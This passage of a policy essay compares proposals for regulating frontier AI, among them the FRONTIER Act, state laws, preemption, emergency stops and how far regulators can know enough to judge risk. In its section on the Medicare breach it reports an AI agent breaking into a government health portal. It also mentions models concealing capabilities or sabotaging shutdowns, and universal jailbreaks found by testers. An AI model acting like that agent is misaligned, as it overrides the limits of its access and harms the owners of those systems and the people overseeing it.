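Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced a narrower successor on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and sort developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would need a safety framework and an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its precautions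 were good enough.

The table compares this bill with the three laws whose division of powers differs most.

| Task | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | EU legislators, with a code of practice for detail | State legislators, and each developer in its own framework | State legislators, and each developer in its own framework | Congress, with minimum requirements from the under secretary |
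| Obtaining information | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Under secretary, with copies for states that ask |
| Detecting breaches | AI Office, with alerts from scientists and other companies | Attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Attorney general and the new office | Mainly private auditors |
| Judging breaches | Commission, subject to the EU's court | Courts | Courts | Courts |
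| Punishing breaches | Commission: up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general sues for up to $1 million, then $3 million | US or state attorneys general sue for up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Stopping a danger | Commission can require withdrawal from the EU market | No specific power | No specific power | Secretary of Commerce |

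On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan push for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). On 19 November, she published a summary of a revised version of the bill, which would set up an Office of AI Security with power to issue corrective orders. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and that Trahan might go ahead without him. They add that her version would require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

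A corrective order would give officials a power between suing for a fine and shutting down a model. For example, they could tell a developer to repair its test environment and let its other work continue. The revision would move the bill closer to the European system. In November, Beyer and two colleagues also released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would include an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

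Companies can agree on standards and look for breaches voluntarily, but punishing a company that refuses to cooperate takes legal power. Safety audits under the voluntary accord of September 2026 between technology executives and President Trump may well uncover a dangerous fault, but the accord gives no official the power to fine a company for ignoring its auditors or order it to stop. A company that lied to the public about its audits might still face a claim under ordinary consumer law.

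### Writing rules

Several legislatures can write rules for the same developers, as California, New York and Illinois have done. The main drawback is that their rules can conflict. A company can meet both a 15-day and a 72-hour reporting deadline by always reporting within 72 hours, but it can't comply with both a state that requires it to publish a test and another that forbids publication because criminals might learn from it.

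So far the states have mostly avoided that kind of conflict by copying each other. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus in these three states, and in bills elsewhere, that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would create a national rule without an act of Congress.

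About a fifth of Americans live in the three states, and the rest can't vote for those states' legislators. If one state set a much stricter rule and developers found it too expensive to maintain a separate model for everyone else, its legislators would be deciding for the whole country. Congress represents all the voters, so the complaint that nobody chose the rule-makers slightly favours a federal law.

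A federal law does not have to leave the details to one official, but Congress can't easily keep up with testing methods. The FRONTIER Act would have the under secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks within 180 days, after public comment, and review them every year. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but not lower them. This partly addresses the worry about regulatory creep, because officials could not extend the rules to smaller companies on their own.

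They would still have a lot of discretion over what counts as safe enough. The bill defines acceptable precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large both are. Congress would not specify how many jobs or medical discoveries justify a given chance of mass death. Each private verifier would propose a method of assessment, and the under secretary would decide whether it was adequate before granting a licence. The verifier and the under secretary would therefore share a choice that Dahl thought no expert could settle.

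A statute could narrow that discretion by fixing a level of risk. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) instead recommends leaving most technical matters, including thresholds, reporting formats and test methods, to competent public bodies because AI changes so quickly. This is sensible for reporting formats, which involve few moral choices, but harder to defend for a threshold of acceptable risk. A legislature could debate that threshold even if it needed experts to measure whether a model had crossed it.

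### Obtaining information

Officials can easily share a report once a company has written it. Different deadlines and definitions create more work, because a company may have to investigate the same event several times and describe it differently for each authority. That paperwork could take engineers away from containing an escaped model in the first hours, which may matter most.

One receiving office would solve most of this, because a developer would report once and the office would send copies to everyone entitled to them. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, since reports would go to the under secretary and state attorneys general could choose to receive them too. The receiving office would not need the power to fine companies or stop their models, so centralising this task adds little to the power that critics fear.

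Sharing reports also creates a security risk. If each recipient had a 2% chance of being hacked in a year, giving the same report to three recipients would raise the chance of at least one leak to about 6%. A report that explained how a model evaded its safeguards could help someone repeat the method. It would be safer to send every state a short notice and give the technical details only to the few officials who needed them.

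The public would see less than either group. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published audits, but would have to explain the omissions. The under secretary and the US attorney general could demand the full version. Officials would therefore have enough information to check the companies, but voters would often have to judge the officials' work from the redacted version.

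### Detecting breaches

Several investigators are more likely to catch a breach than one. If each has an independent 50% chance of noticing it, two will both miss it a quarter of the time, and three will all miss it an eighth of the time. In practice their chances are not independent, because they may all rely on the same documents from the same company. Whistleblowers, outside testers and customers therefore improve detection more than a second office reading the same reports would.

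The shortage of people who can examine a frontier model is the best reason to centralise detection. Suppose a country can hire 30 such engineers and a proper examination takes a team of 15. One agency could run two examinations at once, but six agencies with five engineers each could not run any on their own. The agencies could pool their staff, but that would in effect create a central testing body.

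The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains how a shortage of testers can weaken a seemingly strict rule. Under the framework it examines, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

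This is a strong argument for a public testing team, but the testers don't also need to punish companies. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Britain's AI Safety Institute to become an independent technical body rather than a regulator. Its paper left open whether Britain would eventually need a new regulator for risks that span industries. Companies had cooperated with the Safety Institute partly because it had no power over them, and it could share its knowledge with the regulators that did. But a body without legal powers depends on that cooperation, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse it, so some other authority has to be able to compel access.

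The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private auditors. Developers in the middle tier could hire any competent and financially independent firm to check whether they followed their own frameworks. Only the largest developers would face a licensed verifier that judged whether their precautions were adequate, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. A middle-tier developer could therefore pass its audit by following a poor framework, as long as it met the government's minimum requirements.

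The bill gives some protection against lenient verifiers. The under secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. But the bill would also shield licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This would strengthen Weil's complaint that auditors lose too little when they are wrong. The government itself would have to notice bad auditing, so it would still need good engineers.

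### Judging and punishing breaches

Courts already judge disputes over technical products without a special agency. But judges may interpret the same rule differently, and appeals can take years to settle the disagreement. A central regulator can usually give companies one answer sooner. Delay matters more for decisions about a model ready for release than for past breaches, because a company can pay a fine years later but can't recover years of lost sales.

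Separating the investigator from the judge also protects companies. In California, the attorney general has to persuade a court that a developer broke the law. The European Commission both investigates and decides the case, although the provider can respond to the allegations and challenge the result in court. The Commission may be quicker, but its officials judge a case that their colleagues built.

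Several bodies can punish breaches if the law stops them from charging a company repeatedly for the same thing. The FRONTIER Act shows how this could work. Suppose the Texas attorney general sues a developer for failing to cooperate with its verifier:

1. Texas normally has to notify the US attorney general before it sues.
2. The US attorney general can join the case, or bring a separate federal case over the same violation.
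3. If there is a federal case, Texas's claim goes on hold.
4. If the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits, Texas can continue.

This keeps a second enforcer available if federal officials fail to act. It doesn't fully protect against a federal government friendly to the defendant, which could sue and then settle cheaply. A settlement that bound the parties and resolved the merits would leave Texas with no case to continue. States would also depend on reports and evidence from the federal system.

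The size of a penalty matters more than the number of bodies that can impose it. In the earlier example of two competing developers, a company could gain $1 billion by releasing its model while its rival spent six months testing. Suppose the law required those six months of testing. A $1 million penalty, the most California can seek for one violation, would be a thousandth of the gain. Even if all 50 states each collected $1 million, the company would keep $950 million of it.

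At $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty for one continuing violation would reach about $180 million over six months. A European fine of 3% of annual turnover would exceed $1 billion for a company with turnover above about $33 billion. Real cases could involve several violations, and companies also care about their reputations. But a legislature that wants to deter a profitable breach could raise the maximum fine without creating a new agency.

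### Stopping an imminent danger

An emergency stop differs from the other tasks because nobody can correct a late decision. A court can award damages after a wrongful release, but it can't undo a pandemic that the release caused. The official who orders the stop also has to act before investigators have established all the facts.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if there was no time. This provisional suspension would expire after at most 45 days. A longer suspension would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke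 an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

Several agencies could share the power to stop a model, but the result depends on whether one of them can act alone. Suppose three agencies assess each model independently. Each recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly wants to stop a safe one 5% of the time.

| Who must agree to a stop | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of stopping a safe model |
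|---|---|---|
| One agency, with no others involved | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of the three | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three agencies to agree gives better results than relying on one, for both dangerous and safe models. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because agencies with the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. The figures also don't account for delay. An escaped AI agent can copy itself or break into more systems while the second agency is still reading the first one's report.

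A legislature could avoid most of this delay by letting one official stop a model at once and requiring somebody else to confirm the order within a few days. The FRONTIER Act has a short first stage, but the secretary would decide on both the first stop and the longer order. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary, a subordinate whom the secretary chooses, but would not need the under secretary's agreement. If a separate body decided on the longer order, the first stop would be just as fast, and a mistaken or politically motivated one would be easier to end. Court review would come after that decision.

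Courts could also order an emergency stop without a regulator. In the United States, a federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order, and in urgent cases can do so without first hearing the other side. An attorney general could ask for one if a statute made it illegal to operate a model that posed an imminent danger. The attorney general would still have to learn of the danger in time, and the judge would probably depend on government experts to explain it. This arrangement divides the power to stop a model, but it needs a well-informed public body to warn of the danger.

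The threshold for an order can matter as much as who issues it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, objects that the bill's strongest powers apply only to catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The alarming break-in at Hugging Face would not have justified an order unless officials could show a present or impending risk on that scale. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the break-in Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules could require a developer to repair a weak test environment long before anyone needed an emergency stop.

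A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would instead give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Under the bill, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the department could order a shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce, according to *Congress introduces AI kill switch bill after OpenAI cybersecurity incident*. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* lists a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Developers would also have to maintain the technical means to cut off users and shut a model down. They would have 15 days to report incidents such as a model concealing a capability or sabotaging a shutdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

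The technical requirement matters whichever department is in charge, because an official's order is useless if the company can't carry it out. An order is also of limited use once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, since copies will remain on other people's computers.

If both bills became law unchanged, two departments might claim authority over the same emergency. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other attempt.

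Naming a single authority could take power away from other officials as well as give it to the one named, which complicates the claim that a central authority always concentrates power. The Commerce Department used export controls to stop Fable 5. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who acted because they feared an imminent catastrophe would have to follow a procedure with deadlines, written reasons and reports to Congress. They might still avoid it by giving another reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign rival.

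The case for a single authority is therefore strongest for the emergency stop, at least for the first few days. That authority does not need to write the rules, run the audits or collect the fines. A regulator with only this power would be central and have a lot of discretion, but would rarely use it. The enlightened dictatorship objection is weaker against such a body than against an agency that must approve every release.

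### One national rule or fifty state rules

The dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is about who writes the rules. It is often confused with the separate dispute over a central regulator. Congress could write one rule and let 50 state attorneys general enforce it, or it could create a powerful federal agency and still let states add stricter rules.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, mostly takes the first course. States could not place new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, or incident reporting. The audit clause also covers certification or other approval as a condition of release, so it would probably prevent a state from creating its own licensing agency for such risks. State attorneys general could still sue over breaches of the federal rules. States would keep their general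 laws, child protection laws and power to regulate how people use AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

Some supporters of free markets, though often wary of central power, prefer a single federal rule for AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute about Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed AI framework, Londono (2026) calls for a "unifying, preemptive statute" and argues that experience with other digital technologies has shown a regulatory patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A company that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy every state, so each new state law can add costs everywhere. On this view, a national rule is compatible with limited government because it replaces many sets of restrictions with one.

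The argument for uniformity is strongest when state rules conflict or cover thousands of ordinary businesses. It is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws are similar and KPMG thinks only a few companies may currently meet their thresholds. A company that can spend billions of dollars on a model has the resources to fill in three incident forms. Londono's case is for uniform rules, so it would support a central regulator only if different enforcers applied the same federal rule so inconsistently that they recreated the patchwork.

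An economist at the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws. States enacted 131 of these in 2025 alone, on many different subjects, so the total is little guide to the cost of three laws on catastrophic risk.

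Such estimates leave out a drawback of uniformity. If Congress adopts a weak rule, or federal officials stop enforcing a good one, preemption stops states from making up for it with their own rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed for frontier safety, but thought that its sweeping preemption, as written, would make the country worse off. Without preemption, states can also try different rules before Congress chooses one. Illinois's audit requirement will produce evidence about whether outside audits work, if it stays in force long enough.

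Trahan's November revision would replace the ban on state rules with what she calls "floor preemption". Suppose the federal law required a report within 15 days, one state allowed 30 days and another allowed 72 hours. The original ban would replace both state deadlines with the federal one, while a floor would replace only the 30-day deadline. Companies would still have to follow different state rules where those were stricter than the federal one.

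Many rules are harder to rank than deadlines. A state might require two audits a year by any competent firm, and federal law might require one by a licensed verifier. Either could protect the public better, depending on the quality of the auditors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which state laws were "more protective". If a federal agency decided, it would gain some control over state legislation. If courts decided, companies might wait years for an answer.

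President Trump's administration has tried to displace state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state AI laws where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

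Congress has so far been unwilling to give the industry a broad ban on state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that even with all three federal branches involved, preemption will require a compromise between the parties. Such a compromise might create one national set of rules in return for stronger federal duties and continued state enforcement. This would satisfy much of Londono's demand for uniformity without giving one agency sole control.

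## Whether regulators can know enough to decide for others

Somebody has to judge how dangerous an AI model is, however a legislature divides power over developers. Critics doubt that officials can know this, or know what would be best for the people their decisions affect. This objection is strongest against a central regulator, because its mistakes affect everyone.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

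Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether one central authority should plan an economy or many people should plan for themselves. He thought the answer depended on which kind of knowledge mattered most. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might know best on scientific questions. But people also rely on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Such facts change too quickly and vary too much from place to place for anyone to send them to a central board as statistics.

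Hayek argued that prices let people use this knowledge without a board. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. Hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

A regulator that had to approve every use of AI in society would mostly be guessing, because it would know too little about each case. Whether a chatbot helps in a classroom, for example, depends on the pupils, the teacher and what else the school could do with the money.

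Whether a model can help design a pathogen doesn't depend on local circumstances. Few people know enough biology to test this, and another team can repeat the test. Hayek conceded this kind of scientific knowledge to experts. Prices can't replace it, because a subscription price reflects what the model is worth to its user, not the danger to strangers.

Hayek qualified the concession by adding that relying on experts merely shifts the difficulty to choosing them. A regulator may also need to know more than the test result. Applying the FRONTIER Act's standard, for example, would require estimating a model's benefits, which depend on what millions of users will do with it. Many of those users won't know until they have tried it. A regulator would need to know much less if it only had to decide whether a danger exceeded a fixed limit.

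Koonin (2026), a former US under secretary for science, reaches almost the opposite conclusion about which rules can work in *Regulating AI Development*. He considers rules on the use of AI workable but doubts that governments can control its development, mainly because a government has authority over the hospitals and employers that use AI within its borders but not over developers abroad. He also doubts that safety tests before release would be effective, because models pose so many kinds of risk, people can use them in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. Testers who find a particular dangerous ability in a model can't rule out others.

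### How far experts disagree

The choice of experts would matter less if they agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey that asked a panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The survey defined AGI as a system that can outperform leading professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median of 2047.

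The AI Futures Project, a smaller forecasting group, expects rapid progress much sooner. It forecasts the date when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the group reported slightly earlier dates again, but noted that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

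The two forecasts disagree less than the gap of about 20 years suggests, because a company could automate its programming long before AI outperformed the best lawyers at a reasonable price. They still support different policies. A government that expected little change before the 2040s could wait for better tests before creating a licensing agency, while a government that expected AI to take over AI programming in 2028 would have to act with the tests it had.

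Earlier forecasts give some idea of how much to trust these. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters to predict developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, though the median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member's.

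Newer forecasts became outdated even faster. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before that survey closed, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

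*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) finds that forecasters moved their AGI dates closer in 2023 and 2024, further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026. But AI advances have surprised them more often by coming early than by coming late. That is a reason for regulators not to wait until most experts see a danger coming, and to rely more on tests of existing models than on predictions about future ones.

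Tests can't settle disagreements about long-run risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes how discussion and prize money failed to get experts and superforecasters to agree, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped they would. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. People who had done better on the short-run questions did not consistently favour either view, so a government can't use track records to decide whose estimate to trust. This is Hayek's problem of choosing the experts, and a government's choice of advisers may determine its policy.

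### Why compute thresholds go out of date

When a legislature writes a technical measure into a statute, it locks in what experts knew at the time. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Suppose a model needs that much training today before it can help someone build a weapon, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After three years, a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold, and the law would not cover it.

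Meanwhile, chips are getting cheaper, so more companies can afford to train models above the threshold, including some well behind the frontier. The same threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and catch fairly harmless ones. The training total also excludes the extra time OpenAI's o1 spent working on its answers, which improved them.

The AI Futures Project uses training compute in its own forecasts, but now calls the idea that this single number determines capability "increasingly fraught". It assumes in its forecasting model that developers get more capability from the same training compute each year as their software improves.

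In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock recommend legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds to release outdated large models from the rules, but not lower them to cover a dangerous small model. Congress could allow temporary reductions that would lapse unless it confirmed them within a few months.

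### Approving something harmful or blocking something beneficial

A regulator that decides whether products may go on sale can approve a harmful one or block a beneficial one. Officials usually get more blame for the first mistake. If a product kills people, journalists can interview the families and find out who approved it. People who die because officials blocked a product usually never learn that it could have helped them.

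US drug approval is the best-documented case. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. President Kennedy gave her a medal, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers attributed part of the fall to different causes. But patients who know what they are missing can push regulators to be less cautious, as AIDS activists did in 1988 when they protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

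The FDA is too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. Its conventional standard allows roughly a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the standard that would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and had no good treatment, that standard allowed a chance of around 25%. For prostate cancer the figure was below 2%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

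More staff can also reduce delays without a matching rise in harm. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on reviews. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the quicker approvals had saved well over 100,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs approved under this system and later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

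A hypothetical release decision shows how a regulator might weigh the two mistakes for AI. A new model would bring $5 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $200 billion in harm. Releasing it at once is worth $3 billion on average, which is $5 billion minus 1% of $200 billion. The regulator could first test it for a few months, which would cost $0.5 billion in delayed benefits. The test catches 90% of flawed models but wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and the regulator blocks every model that fails.

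Out of 1,000 such models, 10 would be flawed and 990 safe. The regulator would block 9 flawed models and 99 safe ones, and would release the other 892. Each release would bring $4.5 billion in benefits, and the one flawed model among them would cause $200 billion of harm. The net benefit averages about $3.8 billion for each of the 1,000 models, so testing is better than immediate release. The regulator would be right to block every model that fails the test, even though eleven of every twelve would have been safe, because a one-in-twelve chance of $200 billion of harm is an expected harm of nearly $17 billion, which exceeds the $4.5 billion benefit of release.

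The best choice changes if the chance of a flaw is 0.1% instead of 1%.

| Decision | Average value if the chance of a flaw is 1% | Average value if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | $3.0 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Test, and release only if the model passes | $3.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 |

An official who would lose her job after a disaster, but face no criticism for lost benefits, has a reason to choose the bottom row in both cases. Even an honest official has to know which column applies, and the specialists and superforecasters of 2022 disagreed about the chance of extinction by almost as large a factor as the one between the columns. The averages also give no extra weight to catastrophes, and someone who gave them more might insist on testing even at 0.1%.

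The comparison with drugs supports some extra caution about AI, because nobody can recall a downloaded model the way the FDA can withdraw a bad drug. But the FDA has an easier job than an AI regulator would. As Koonin points out, it approves discrete products with a known chemical composition and a testable mechanism.

AI officials might also face pressure to approve too much. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary scheme for sharing frontier models with federal evaluators, after withdrawing a more ambitious draft. Koonin reports that Trump did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. Under such a government, an official might expect more blame for delaying a model than for accepting a small chance of disaster.

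### The Medicare breach and the information gap

Officials can weigh only the risks they know about. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

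Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after looking back through billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's security staff didn't find the email until the next afternoon, and they confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

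OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's delay and said investigators would also ask why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the breach. If a 72-hour deadline like New York's had applied, Australia would have heard by about 15 August. But for up to 54 days before that, the company apparently had not noticed what its agent had done. A regulator that demanded OpenAI's records in July might have received a huge number of unreviewed logs. To close this gap, a law would have to make developers monitor their agents as well as report what they find. The case also weakens the argument that companies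 should make such decisions because they know their own systems best.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has learned a good deal from testing models that companies share voluntarily, in some cases before release. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said it had found a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But the safeguards were improving. The time its experts needed to find such a method rose about fortyfold, from minutes to hours, between two models released six months apart. The institute also found that models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 10% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025.

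These results count against the claim that officials can't understand frontier AI. They also show an advantage of central testing, since the institute can compare models that rival companies would not open to each other. But the institute depends on companies to provide the models. Testers might have discovered that OpenAI's internal agent could break into a website if the company had let them examine it. Somebody would have had to check the agent's logs for them to learn that it had already done so.

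### Starting with principles and adding rules

Some supporters of regulation agree that officials do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend in *From Principles to Rules* that governments begin mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Regulators and outside parties would closely watch how developers met them, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. As knowledge grew, governments would probably replace more of the principles with specific rules, such as a requirement that developers test for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol.

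Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues think developers are better placed than officials to invent safety practices, although developers' incentives differ from the public's. Schuett and colleagues also assume that officials can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. This is plausible, since a reviewer can often find the weak point in a plan she couldn't have written. In the British tests, the institute's staff found ways past safeguards that companies had designed, which gives the assumption some support.

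The drawback is that officials would have the most discretion when they knew the least. Under a duty to be safe, an inexperienced official could accept a poor plan or demand pointless changes, and the developer would have no precise rule to cite in response. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong. One assumption is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, which is more plausible for a company with billions of dollars than for a start-up.

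Winter and Bullock would delay more of the restrictions. They want governments to prepare first by imposing reporting duties, protecting whistleblowers, setting up secure ways to share information and building the capacity to test models before release. They expect these measures to burden companies very little and to be funded mainly with public money. Officials would have less discretion over developers in the early years, but also less power to stop a danger that arrived before they were ready.

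Koonin opposes approval before release, but he too would require American developers to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what officials may do with the information rather than whether they should have it.

### Letting experts estimate and legislators choose

Experts could estimate risks while elected legislators decide which ones to accept, which would respect Estlund's distinction between expertise and authority. This division of labor works reasonably well for risks that experts can measure, such as the risk that an aircraft part will fail.

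Having experts measure risks and legislators decide which to accept works less well when the experts have to choose what to measure. Legislators can't accept or reject a risk that nobody has looked for. A team that tests only for biological weapons may estimate that risk very well but leave the legislature unaware that an agent sent to research health spending might break into a government website. If the team has money for only one of these tests, its choice affects which risks the public takes.

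The division also fails when experts disagree, because the outcome can depend on how officials combine their estimates. Suppose the model in the earlier example fails its test, and five experts estimate the chance that it is flawed at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%. Release is worthwhile only if the chance is below 2.25%, because the remaining benefits are $4.5 billion and the possible harm is $200 billion. An official who used the median estimate of 2% would release the model, while one who used the average of 3.1% would block it. Medians worked well for short-run questions in the 2022 tournament, but this does not establish how to combine estimates of a rare catastrophe.

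A legislature could reduce this problem by choosing the method in advance and requiring officials to publish every estimate. Legislators would still need experts to explain what the methods imply, and the wording of the explanation could influence their choice, as it did in the Kahneman and Tversky experiment that Dahl cites. Legislators also couldn't vote on every model. If a new kind of danger appeared after the law passed, officials would have to wait for another vote or decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

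## Whether governments or companies would misuse the powers

Officials who measured AI risks perfectly could still use their powers for other purposes. A government might punish a developer whose models embarrass it, and a large developer might persuade officials to keep its competitors out. People in the United States have been making both accusations since 2025.

### Vague terms and a hostile government

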